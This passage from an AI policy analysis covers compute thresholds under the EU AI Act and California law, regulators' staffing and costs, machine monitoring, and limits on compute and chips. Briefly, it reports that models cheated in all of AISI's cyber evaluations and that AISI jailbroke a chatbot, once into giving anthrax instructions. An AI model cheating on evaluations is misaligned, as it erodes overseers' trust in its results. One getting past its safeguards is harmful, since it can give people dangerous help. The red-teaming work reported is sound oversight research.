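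An analyst should also check what each source counts as a model. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. Its forecast covers only "notable" models, which makes little difference to the count near the frontier but a large difference at lower levels of compute. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10²³ FLOP, and only 156 of them were notable.

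### A fixed and a relative line over three years

GovAI also considered a relative threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Its median forecast for such a line is a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. (That is an annual figure, so it adds up to about 60 models over the four years and should not be compared directly with the totals in the table above.)

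A simple example shows which models each kind of threshold covers. Suppose 154 developers each train one new model a year. In the first year, four of them use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP each, and developers in successive groups of 10, 20, 40 and 80 each use a fifth as much as those in the group before. Each developer's compute grows fivefold every year. Training a model with a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP in the first year, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year.

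| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed line (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Relative line (FLOP) | 4 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| Compute the ability takes (FLOP) | 10²⁶ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| New models over the fixed line | 4 | 14 | 34 | 74 |
| New models over the relative line | 14 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| New models with the ability | 4 | 34 | 154 | 154 |

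At first, the fixed threshold covers exactly the models that have the ability. By the second year it covers more than eight times as many models but still misses 120 that have the ability. The relative threshold keeps the number of models covered constant, but by the second year it misses 140 that have the ability. To catch every model with the ability, a regulator would have to lower the threshold each year and cover all 154 developers from the second year onwards.

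Real developers' budgets grow at different rates, and an ability may need a minimum amount of compute however good the algorithms become. Slower growth among small developers would delay the ability's spread, but the basic problem would remain that the relative threshold rises while the compute needed for the ability falls.

### Moving the line

Raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ would at first sharply reduce the number of covered models, without making the exempted models any less capable. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 would clearly remain from Epoch AI's list, though some of the eight models without a compute figure might too. But the compute used in the largest training runs is growing fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets only about 17 months of growth. GovAI expects that by the end of 2028, about half as many models will be above 10²⁶ as above 10²⁵.

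Lowering the threshold would catch efficient models but also cover many ordinary ones. At the rental price used in the previous section, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.9 million, which many start-ups can afford. Officials would also have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved. The EU's power to designate individual models is a better way to deal with a few dangerous ones below the threshold, provided officials find out about them.

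A threshold set relative to the largest training run makes the number of covered models easier to predict, but one unusually large run can distort it. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, and a threshold at a tenth of its compute would have been 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would have excluded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the leading models of the time, which Anthropic released the same month and which Epoch AI estimates took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

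Developers would also find it hard to plan, since a competitor's training run could change the threshold while theirs was under way. Regulators could avoid this by setting the threshold once a year, based on the largest run of the previous year. They would still need to know how much compute that run used, and few companies publish this. Providers' confidential notifications to the Commission would help.

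### Measuring something else

Capability tests measure what regulators care about more directly than compute does. But nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, and with hundreds of models on the market, regulators need a way to decide which to test. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use tests after a compute threshold, not in place of one. Developers also have an incentive to train for any test that carries legal consequences, or to keep a model's score below the level that triggers them.

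A regulator could instead set the threshold in effective compute, which adjusts a run's FLOP for algorithmic progress. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk than raw compute, but much harder to measure. Under Ho's range for the annual algorithmic gain, the adjustment over three years could be anything from 8-fold to 125,000-fold, so a company facing a fine could easily dispute whichever number the regulator chose.

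Counting inference compute would account for reasoning models, which get better results by doing more work per answer, but total inference compute mostly measures popularity. A chatbot that answers a billion requests a day at 10¹⁴ FLOP each performs 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, however limited its abilities. Popularity still affects how much harm a failure could do, and Heim and Koessler suggest combining training compute with the number of users to gauge that harm. Compute per answer is a closer measure of capability, but users can change it through a model's effort setting, and a company that publishes a model's weights can't control how much compute others use to run it.

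Regulating by the size of the developer avoids most of these measurements. Revenue appears in a company's accounts, and better algorithms don't reduce it. But this approach can miss a small company with a dangerous model, which cheaper training makes more likely. California's two levels of duties partly address this, because a small developer above 10²⁶ FLOP still has to publish reports and disclose incidents. A small developer that reaches the same abilities with 10²⁵ FLOP has neither duty.

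According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier state bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million, and a state agency would have set the compute figure from 2027. If chips keep improving at the recent rate, the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP will fall from about $185 million to below $100 million in about a year and a half. After five years, only runs above 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would cost enough to qualify. A cost test therefore raises the compute threshold automatically as chips improve, but it doesn't adjust for better algorithms.

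The governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The next bill, SB 53, at first let the Attorney General update its definition of a foundation model, but the official summary of the final version no longer mentions this power (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). California's legislature would therefore have to pass an amendment to change the 10²⁶ figure, whereas the Commission can change the EU's figure by itself.

Of these designs, the most workable seems to be a compute threshold that regulators revise every year, combined with the power to designate models below it. The threshold gives developers a number they can plan around, and the designation power gives regulators some way to oversee efficient models that fall below it. Regulators will still miss models that nobody brings to their attention.

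### The European dispute over 10²⁵

France and Germany wanted the Commission to raise the threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The French company Mistral is the only EU developer on Epoch AI's list, with Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and Mistral Large 2 at 2.1 × 10²⁵. A threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ would have excluded both, along with GPT-4 and about ten other models.

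Outside experts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, also supported revising the threshold, together with a mechanism for rebuttal. The Act already lets a provider argue that its model is an exception, so they presumably wanted something broader or easier to use. The two proposals fit together reasonably well, because a threshold that is too low does less harm if providers can have harmless models exempted. If the threshold is too high, the Commission has to discover dangerous models without a notification.

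The Commission preferred to make a change through a delegated act, which the existing law lets it adopt, rather than through the wider simplification of EU digital rules. It planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025. MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* reported that the Commission's Joint Research Centre had also published six reports on models' capabilities, categorisation and risks.

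LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. The note gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk, though it was unclear whether they would be postponed beyond 2026. If these are the criteria for designating models below the threshold, delaying them would weaken the main safeguard against efficient models.

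By April the Commission had still not committed to a new number, despite requests from experts and governments. Bertuzzi described the choice as an early test of how the Act would balance adaptability against legal predictability. In July the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which postponed some of the Act's other duties but left the threshold at 10²⁵.

Enforcement began the following week, using that figure. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu reports that more than 30 providers received them.

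## Estimating how much work oversight will need

Once a threshold has determined which models fall under extra rules, regulators need people, money and computation to apply those rules. The oversight burden is roughly the sum of three products:

- models × cost per evaluation
- computing sites × cost per inspection
- uses × share reviewed × cost per review

Efficiency gains can change both the number of things to check and the cost of checking each one, sometimes in opposite directions.

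| Term | Effect of efficiency on the number | Effect of efficiency on the cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Models | More developers can afford to train a capable one | Each token costs less, but more capable models need longer tests |
| Sites | Little change while large owners expand existing sites, but a steep rise if small clusters become sufficient | Very little, because inspectors still have to visit |
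| Uses | Rises whenever a lower price attracts more use | Falls for machine checks and hardly changes for human ones |

The burden also depends on the standard. Reading a developer's safety report takes far less work than repeating the developer's tests.

### The staff regulators have

The EU unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in July 2026, days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, gave a slightly higher count of over 40, out of more than 140 in the whole office, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a total of 71 people for this unit and a second one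 that handles regulation and compliance, and reports that about 40 more posts are expected in 2027.

Some of the AI Office's powers take much more work to use than others. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the office can evaluate a model directly and inspect its source code. In August it began with the option that takes the least work, written requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions, according to Mätzler. Evaluations would need far more specialists, and Christoph considers the pool of qualified outside evaluators even more limited than the office's own staff. The policy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

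Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more testers. It says it has over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. In October the government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. But AISI has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell it how they train their models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

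The American counterpart receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) found that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law and authorise funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

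Spending more does not quickly bring in more evaluators. AISI pays staff below its senior leaders up to £145,000 a year, and The Star reports that many of them gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two people had left the AI Office for AISI in 2025, so oversight bodies also compete with each other for staff.

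### How far 36 people can go

GovAI forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, or about three to nine for each of the 36 staff. This ratio overstates the work, because the forecast is cumulative and includes old models that developers have replaced. There were 33 known models above that threshold in mid-2025, so reaching the forecast range would take roughly 20 to 80 new models a year.

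Suppose a full evaluation takes 22 person-weeks: two to read the developer's documents and 20 to test the model independently. With 44 working weeks in a year, that is half a year's work for one person. Evaluating 20 new models a year would take 10 people, and evaluating 80 would take 40. If the regulator read the documents for all 80 but tested only one model in five, 11 people would be enough.

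The 20-week figure is an assumption, and the length of real tests varies widely. An AISI team that attacks models to find weaknesses got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But it takes much longer to show that a model has few weaknesses than to find one.

On these numbers, 36 people could test a reasonable sample of new models if they did little else, but they also have to respond to incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred and what the companies had changed since.

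The estimate also covers only models above the threshold. If regulators want to test every model with a dangerous ability, the number to test can grow much faster as algorithms improve. In the previous section's example, the number of models with the ability rose from 4 to 154 in two years, while the number above a fixed threshold rose from 4 to 34.

The AI Act requires developers to do much of the testing themselves, which saves the regulator work but makes it dependent on their choices. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose those decisions. This makes their results hard to compare. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that companies either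 produce the evidence themselves or choose the firms that do.

An open letter that Uuk summarises asks the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims about compute use and test results. This would move some work from developers back to the regulator. Governments could share the extra work, as AISI and its American counterpart did when they jointly tested Kimi K3.

### Why an evaluation can become more expensive

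AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows why evaluations may cost more even as tokens get cheaper. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task. When AISI raised that limit from 2.5 million to 50 million, the estimated length of cybersecurity tasks that the most capable models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. Length here means how long a skilled human would take to do the task.

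Tests with the smaller limit missed some abilities. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's set of short cyber exercises needed more than 10 million tokens, and no model finished the 20-hour simulated network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from a larger budget than older ones did. On a set of health questions, though, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

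For a rough estimate, suppose an evaluator runs 100 tasks ten times each and every attempt uses its full token budget. At $1.42 per million tokens, the average price of GPT-5.5 in Ramp's data, the tests would cost $3,550 with the smaller limit and $71,000 with the larger one. The 22 person-weeks would cost about $97,500 at AISI's top pay of about $195,000 a year, so computation is no longer a minor expense with the larger limit.

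AISI also found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a human would take. It had earlier estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, or grows about sixfold a year. If evaluators lengthen their tests at that rate and token prices stay the same, the $71,000 token cost rises to about $417,000 after a year. If token prices fall by 40% a year, the rate in Zhu's quality-adjusted index, it rises to $250,000. With staff included, the evaluation costs two to three times as much as a year earlier.

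The higher figure may be more accurate for leading models. A company can switch to a cheaper model when prices are high, but an evaluator has to test the model in question. The prices of some flagship models also rose during 2026. AISI is trying to use cheaper runs to predict how a model would perform with a large budget, which would reduce the cost if it worked.

Longer tests can take more staff time too. AISI found that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so someone has to check whether a high score reflects real ability.

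### Inspecting computing sites

A regulator could locate most of the world's AI compute from the records of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five companies that held 71% of it at the end of 2025. The biggest sites are also hard to hide, and Epoch AI tracks them through satellite images and building permits. The largest it knows of, Amazon and Anthropic's site at New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts.

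Satellite images cannot show what the chips are computing, so inspections may be necessary. If a regulator visited each of the 86 large sites in Epoch AI's data twice a year, and each visit took eight person-weeks including preparation and reporting, the work would take 1,376 person-weeks a year, or about 31 inspectors.

Doubling the number of chips at a site doesn't necessarily double the work of inspecting it. If someone has tampered with 1% of the chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one tampered chip, whether the site has 10,000 chips or 700,000.

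Efficiency becomes a problem when a small cluster is enough to train a dangerous model. The table shows how many H100 chips a 100-day training run needs if they run at 30% of full speed. At the end of 2025, owners other than the five companies held compute equivalent to about 5.8 million H100s, and the last column shows how many clusters of the required size that would make.

| Training run | H100 chips | Power | Possible clusters outside the five companies |
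|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 39,000 | 42 megawatts | 150 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,900 | 4.2 megawatts | 1,500 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 390 | 0.4 megawatts | 15,000 |

A tenfold algorithmic gain moves a given ability down one row. The last column is an upper limit, because many of these chips sit in larger clusters or spend their time answering requests. Still, visiting 1,500 clusters twice a year would take about 545 inspectors. For comparison, Epoch AI lists just over 500 large clusters worldwide. Inspectors would also have to know where the clusters were, and a 0.4-megawatt site is much harder to pick out from satellite images than a one-gigawatt site.

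Renting reduces this problem, because a small developer that trains on Amazon's or Microsoft's chips appears in that company's customer records even if the chips it uses would fit in a small building. Developers that own their chips or rent from a little-known supplier are the hardest to find.

### Monitoring use

The number of uses can grow much faster than the number of models or sites. If use grows 44-fold and the cost of a machine check falls by 83%, in line with token use and prices on OpenRouter in 2026, checking every use by machine costs about 7.5 times as much as before (44 × 0.17). A human review team of fixed size covers 2.3% of the share it covered before, so a team that reviewed one use in 100 now reviews about one in 4,400.

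The cost of machine checking is less of a problem for providers, because their customers' spending grows about as fast. A provider could have a small model read everything that passes through a large one. If the small model costs a twentieth as much per token, as GPT-5-nano does compared with GPT-5.5, one reading would add roughly 5% to the cost of running the large model. That percentage stays the same however much use grows, but it would be much higher if the small model missed too much and the provider had to check with a large one. A public agency running its own checks would face the same 7.5-fold increase without the growing revenue.

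Only part of this growth comes from efficiency. If the price elasticity is 1, an 83% price fall alone raises use 5.9-fold. Checking everything by machine then costs the same as before, but the share of tasks the human team can check falls to 17% of what it was. The cost of full machine checking follows the formula for spending, so cheaper tokens raise it only if the elasticity is above 1. The share checked by humans shrinks at any elasticity above zero, because it depends on the formula for the number of tasks.

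Token counts can also exaggerate how much there is to check. The 20-step agent job in the earlier example used 210 times as many tokens as a single question, but its final record is 20 times as long, and a monitor can read it once. Checks meant to stop an agent before it does harm have to run during the job, but they can focus on what is new at each step.

### When machine evaluation becomes cheap

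The efficiency gains that increase the use of AI also make AI reviewers cheaper. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* predicts that organisations will then run many more checks, and calls this a "Jevons hypothesis for machine evaluation". Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe AI, returns a decision with a probability attached, so other software can act on it directly.

The paper describes a hypothetical firm that goes from checking 10% of its transactions to checking all of them, and an organisation that judges a proposal against 20 criteria instead of three. An organisation that made both changes would run 67 times as many checks, and the cost per check would have to fall by 98.5% to keep total spending the same. The extra checks could improve oversight, because a 10% sample misses nine out of ten isolated incidents, however carefully people review it.

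The hypothesis still needs testing. According to the paper, when checking takes fewer resources, the bottleneck may move to collecting evidence, choosing criteria and handling the cases the machine flags, and the total demand for human review could rise or fall.

An example shows how the work of oversight could rise. Suppose people have a million conversations a day with a service, and one in 10,000 is harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags about 1,095 conversations a day, of which only 95 are harmful. If a reviewer can check 100 flagged conversations a day, the provider needs 11 reviewers.

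If use grows 44-fold and nothing else changes, the provider needs 482 reviewers. Even a monitor that never raised a false alarm would flag 4,180 harmful conversations a day, enough work for 42 reviewers. The provider could automate the response to the clearest cases, for instance by blocking them, but people would still have to set the rules and handle complaints.

A second monitor helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Of the 4,400 harmful conversations a day, one monitor misses 220. Adding a second monitor with independent errors would reduce that to 11, but adding one that missed the same conversations would leave it at 220. Real monitors probably fall in between. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* cites a study in which nine leading AI models from seven families judged whether one statement followed from another. Their combined verdicts contained about as much information as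 two independent votes. The ratio could be quite different for detecting misuse, but an overseer who counts nine agreeing monitors as nine separate confirmations would be far too confident.

Making checks cheaper does not help when the criterion is wrong or the evidence is missing. A monitor that looks for the names of dangerous pathogens will miss someone who asks a series of innocent-looking questions, however many times it runs. A monitor that reads only a summary can't recover an important detail the summary leaves out. Specialists have to notice such gaps, and regulators are already short of specialists. Monitors also need testing, and AISI has begun to look for weaknesses by attacking the monitors that leading AI companies use internally.

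Machine evaluation therefore seems most useful for routine checks with clear criteria. It can also do part of an expert's work. For example, AISI's staff used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot until it gave instructions for making anthrax, but people still had to decide that anthrax was worth testing and recognise that the answer was dangerous.

### Adding up the estimate

The next table combines the examples, in millions of dollars. A public agency evaluates 50 new models and inspects 86 sites in the first year. In the second, it evaluates 75 models and inspects 100 sites, with longer tests and token prices 40% lower. One AI company with a $200 million inference bill spends 5% of it on machine checks and employs human reviewers at an assumed $100,000 each. Its use grows 44-fold while the cost per check falls by 83%.

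| Item | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating models | 8.4 | 26.1 |
| Inspecting sites | 6.1 | 7.1 |
| Machine checks of use | 10.0 | 75.0 |
| Human review of flagged use | 1.1 | 48.2 |
| Total | 25.6 | 156.4 |

The agency's costs rise 2.3-fold and the company's about 11-fold, so the total depends heavily on whether the law makes companies pay for monitoring. Small clusters could change the agency's share even more, because inspecting 1,500 of them in the second year instead of 100 large sites would cost about $106 million.

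These costs come from all growth, including growth that would have happened without efficiency gains. At an elasticity of 1, the price fall alone would leave the company's machine checks at $10 million and raise human review to $6.4 million. At an elasticity of 1.5, machine checks would cost about $24 million and human review about $16 million. Even then, efficiency gains would account for only about a quarter of the $112 million increase in the company's bill, with the rest coming from better models and new customers.

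## Choosing rules that hold as efficiency improves

Governments can limit the energy or computation that AI uses, as well as inspect what the industry builds. A limit would slow the growth in oversight work, but how long it stays effective depends on how later efficiency gains affect it.

### A standard, a tax and a cap

Suppose customers buy 100 tasks a year, each task takes one unit of computation, and a unit costs $1. Computation is the only cost, and the price elasticity is 1.5. A better algorithm then halves the computation per task, and a few years later another halves it again. The table shows what happens under each of four rules the government could introduce when the first algorithm arrives.

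| Rule | Computation after one gain | Computation after two gains | Tasks after two gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requiring the best algorithm | 141 | 200 | 800 |
| Tax of 26% on computation, never changed | 100 | 141 | 566 |
| Tax that rises from 26% to 59% | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Cap of 100 units with tradable permits | 100 | 100 | 400 |

The standard does not reduce the rebound. Each task costs half as much, so customers buy 2.83 times as many and computation rises by 41%, just as it would if every provider had switched voluntarily.

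The 26% tax offsets enough of the first price fall to hold computation at 100, but the government would have to raise it to keep computation there after the second gain. To secure the whole expected saving, the tax would have to be 100% after the first gain and 300% after the second, so that a task always cost $1.

Under the cap, providers need a permit for each unit of computation. Competition pushes the price of a permit to 26 cents and then 59 cents, the same as the tax that would have worked. Officials don't need to know the elasticity, which helps because estimates for AI range from below 1 to nearly 7. But if the elasticity were 0.5, computation would fall to 71 after the first gain, and a cap of 100 would have no effect.

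In *Energy Conservation More Effective With Rebound Policy* (2011), van den Bergh ranks policies in much the same way. Only tradable permits both raise the price of energy and limit its total use. Taxes only raise the price, and information campaigns, technical standards and subsidies do neither. Subsidies can add to the rebound because they leave users with more money to spend. Sorrell thinks a carbon price could also work if it kept rising fast enough to offset rebound and income growth. Van den Bergh objects that a government would have to keep gathering information and raising the tax despite political resistance. Permits don't avoid that resistance entirely, since companies facing expensive permits will lobby for a looser cap.

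A cap also limits only the quantity it is set on. In the example, customers still end up with four times as many tasks to monitor, and a developer with 100 units can train a model that would once have taken 400. A cap on chips doesn't stop newer chips from delivering more FLOP each, and under a cap on electricity, gains in both chips and algorithms still raise output.

Another weakness of national limits is that companies can build elsewhere. Van den Bergh (2017), in *Rebound policy in the Paris Agreement*, argues that national climate policies will have serious rebound effects without a binding international treaty.

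### Limiting AI's energy use

Wiesner and colleagues argue that efficiency alone will not limit AI's energy use, and they want governments to cap or tax it. They suggest limiting the energy available to data centres, or giving people and institutions "compute budgets". They also suggest reserving the heaviest reasoning models for work such as cancer research and restricting their use for planning holidays. That last idea would require officials to judge the worth of individual uses, which seems much harder than measuring electricity.

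The usual reply is that efficiency still reduces the energy each task needs. Sorrell's review concluded that promoting efficiency remains an effective way to cut energy use, although many official appraisals had overstated the savings. Legal Planet (2011), an environmental law blog, adds that efficiency makes a carbon tax easier for consumers to bear, and that rebound is an economic gain because people get more of what they want. These arguments are compatible with a cap, since greater efficiency lets people get more out of the capped total.

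Carbon prices are the most familiar way to limit rebound. Freire-González and Ho (2022), in *Policy strategies to tackle rebound effects*, modelled a 5% efficiency gain across the industries of Catalonia. Without other measures, the energy rebound rose from 83% in the first year to 160% in the twentieth. The carbon tax needed to cancel it rose from €5.60 to €9.35 a tonne, and the economy still ended up larger than it would have been without the efficiency gain.

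That tax may be too low, because the paper gives two different targets. The equations require energy use to fall by the full expected saving, but the description of the scenarios only requires it to match that of an economy without the efficiency gain, a rebound of 100%.

A moderate carbon price would do little to restrain AI, because electricity is a small part of the cost of computation. A gas-fired power station emits roughly 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, so a price of $100 a tonne adds about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. For an H100 chip that draws 1.1 kilowatts and rents for $2 an hour, that raises the cost of computation by 2.2%. At an elasticity of 1.5, use falls by about 3%. Matching the 26% tax in the example would take a carbon price of nearly $1,200 a tonne. A moderate price would mostly change how companies generate electricity, which may be enough if the aim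 is to cut emissions.

Electricity grids already impose a physical limit. In August 2026 the governor of Texas called for an audit of every data centre waiting to connect to the grid, where requests totalled an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). At 1.1 kilowatts per chip, that would power over 20 times the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025, so much of the queue is probably speculative. The following month the state adopted softer connection rules than it had proposed in March, with later deadlines and no non-refundable fee (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

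Other grid operators are attaching conditions to new connections. Tom's Hardware's *America's largest grid wants to cut power to new data centers first* describes a plan to cut power first, during a shortage, to new data centres of 50 megawatts or more that don't bring their own generation. In *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, Howland (2026) reports that operators' November filings with the federal energy regulator also covered flexible electricity use and a single one-year review of new power stations and large users.

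These rules limit power at particular sites, and usually only until the grid expands or a company builds its own generators. The number of FLOP that chips perform per joule has been growing by about 30% a year, so a site that kept replacing its chips could double its computation in under three years on the same grid connection.

As a first step, a European Commission regulation requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report to a European database. The reports cover energy, equipment and data traffic, and are due by 15 May each year, according to the industry association EUDCA. In September 2026 the Commission added a rating scheme, with the first labels expected in 2027 and a review by the end of 2028, according to *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (The Brussels Times, 2026). The scheme neither caps electricity use nor requires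 a minimum efficiency, as Nordqvist (2026) notes in *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards*.

Minimum standards may follow. The European Commission plans a proposal for the second quarter of 2027, although the supporting study will run until about early 2028 (*EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). The EU also wants to triple its data-centre capacity. If computing equipment then uses three times as much power, total electricity use would still be 2.75 times as high even if a standard cut cooling and other overheads from 20% to 10% of the equipment's energy.

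Reporting could at least supply figures for setting a cap or a tax. It could also help with AI oversight by revealing sites large enough to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. However, a cluster that could do only 10²⁴ FLOP in that time would fall below the reporting limit.

### Export licences and scarce chips

The United States has required licences for exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. This requirement works like a cap on one group of buyers, but it may have little effect on total compute worldwide, because a manufacturer that can't meet demand will sell any chips it can't export to China to someone else. Smuggling weakens the cap, and so does renting chips abroad unless the rules also cover rentals.

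Critics of the licences argue that scarcity pushes Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Their best example is DeepSeek, which trained its unusually efficient V3 model on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made to comply with the American rules of the time. The economic reasoning is sound but incomplete. In the earlier example, the cap raises the value of a unit of computation from $1 to $1.26, so a method that saves one is worth 26% more.

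But researchers also need chips to test new methods, and a shortage means they can run fewer experiments. Developers with plenty of chips have also made large efficiency gains, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Nobody knows how efficient V3 would have been if DeepSeek could have bought any chip it wanted. Scarcity probably affects which methods a developer looks for, such as ways around slow connections between chips, more than it speeds up progress.

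Better methods would have to improve very quickly to make up for the missing chips. Suppose licences let a developer's training compute only double each year, while its rivals' compute grows fivefold and their methods improve threefold. To keep pace, the developer's own methods must improve 7.5-fold a year. If it publishes them, its rivals can use them too, on many more chips. So even if the critics are right, scarcity might not close the gap between countries, but it would make compute thresholds everywhere go out of date sooner.

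### Barnett's case for keeping restraint possible

Barnett, of MIRI, considers what governments would need if they decided that AI had become too dangerous to develop further. Under the proposed regime, governments would ban training above a set amount of compute and move all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would track chip production so that new chips went only to those sites, and use monitoring devices to check for prohibited training runs. They would also restrict research that could undermine the ban, such as work on more capable general-purpose models or on spreading a training run across many small clusters. Each country would let others verify its compliance.

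Under Barnett's proposal, people could keep using existing models. Barnett wants to stop anyone from training dangerous models, because once a model has been trained, no one can be sure of containing it. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and a developer cannot prove to a rival state that it has deleted every copy.

The research limits distinguish this plan from an ordinary cap. Without them, better algorithms would eventually let someone train a dangerous model below the threshold, perhaps even on a single consumer graphics card. Barnett expects governments will need some research limits for restraint to last more than a few months. If the limits cut the annual algorithmic gain from tenfold to twofold, the compute required would take 13 years instead of four to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²² FLOP.

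Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as "almost impossible" to reverse but gives little direct argument for the rating. The reason is probably that a government can switch off a chip or move it to a monitored site, but it can't make researchers around the world forget a technique. The same reasoning should apply to distributed training, which Barnett rates only as difficult to reverse. The ratings may differ because governments have other responses to distributed training, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters.

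Enforcing the regime would be very hard. Governments would have to find smuggled chips, persuade each other that military sites hid no AI clusters, and keep track of researchers who might move abroad. Barnett proposes regular interviews with researchers and notes that few people can advance the most capable models. Interviews would achieve much less if AI systems did the research. As a precedent for inspections, Barnett cites the nuclear arms treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks despite deep distrust. However, inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can track research ideas.

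Halting development could also cause large losses. Investors have paid for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving, and patients might wait longer for treatments that better models would help find. If states did not trust the monitoring devices, they might have to switch chips off and lose the use of existing models too. Barnett argues that the danger of continuing would probably outweigh the immediate losses. Whether it would depends on how likely a catastrophe is, which evidence about efficiency cannot settle.

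The regime would also concentrate power. Five companies already own most AI compute, and Barnett would steer small buyers towards renting from large providers. Barnett calls the narrow chip supply chain "a governance asset" because it makes production easier to track, but it also lets a few companies and governments decide who may use advanced computation. Limits on research would give officials a reason to suppress legitimate work.

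For now, Barnett asks governments only to prepare, by tracking chips, developing monitoring devices, requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities and talking to rival states. These steps are easier to justify than the ban because they are much less burdensome and would support milder rules too. Preparing early also makes sense if nobody can tell when restraint will become impossible. But Barnett also advises limiting direct chip sales, and that part of the preparation would restrict buyers immediately.

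### Building defences before others catch up

Pilz and colleagues assume that dangerous abilities will spread. The largest developers usually reach them first, so governments could require those developers to test for these abilities and share the results. Defenders could then prepare before other groups caught up. For example, they could use a leading model to find software flaws before criminals had a similar model, and governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA to make instructions for producing a pathogen less useful.

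The main weakness of this approach is that the lag may be short. Suppose defenders need a month to find and fix a set of flaws, and then every two months half of the organisations still exposed install the fixes. About 13% of organisations remain exposed if open-weight models catch up after seven months, compared with 35% if they catch up after four. Both lags are within the range that AISI measured for cybersecurity in 2026. Laws on DNA screening could take years to pass, so governments would have to start before any model had the dangerous ability.

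Developers can lengthen the lag by sharing the weights of their most capable models only with selected researchers. The largest developers also have enough computation to run many copies of a model for defence, which helps even when other groups have models that are nearly as good. But some defences need permissions that people may not want to grant. For example, a system that protects people from manipulation might have to read their private messages.

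More time may not help where attackers have a lasting advantage, as they may in biology. Pilz and colleagues think governments might then have to restrict dangerous models or pause particular kinds of research. They expect a long pause to become harder to maintain as cheaper training lets more groups develop such models. A pause would also require close oversight of computing resources, so even governments that choose to rely on defences have a reason to start tracking chips now, in case they need to pause research later.
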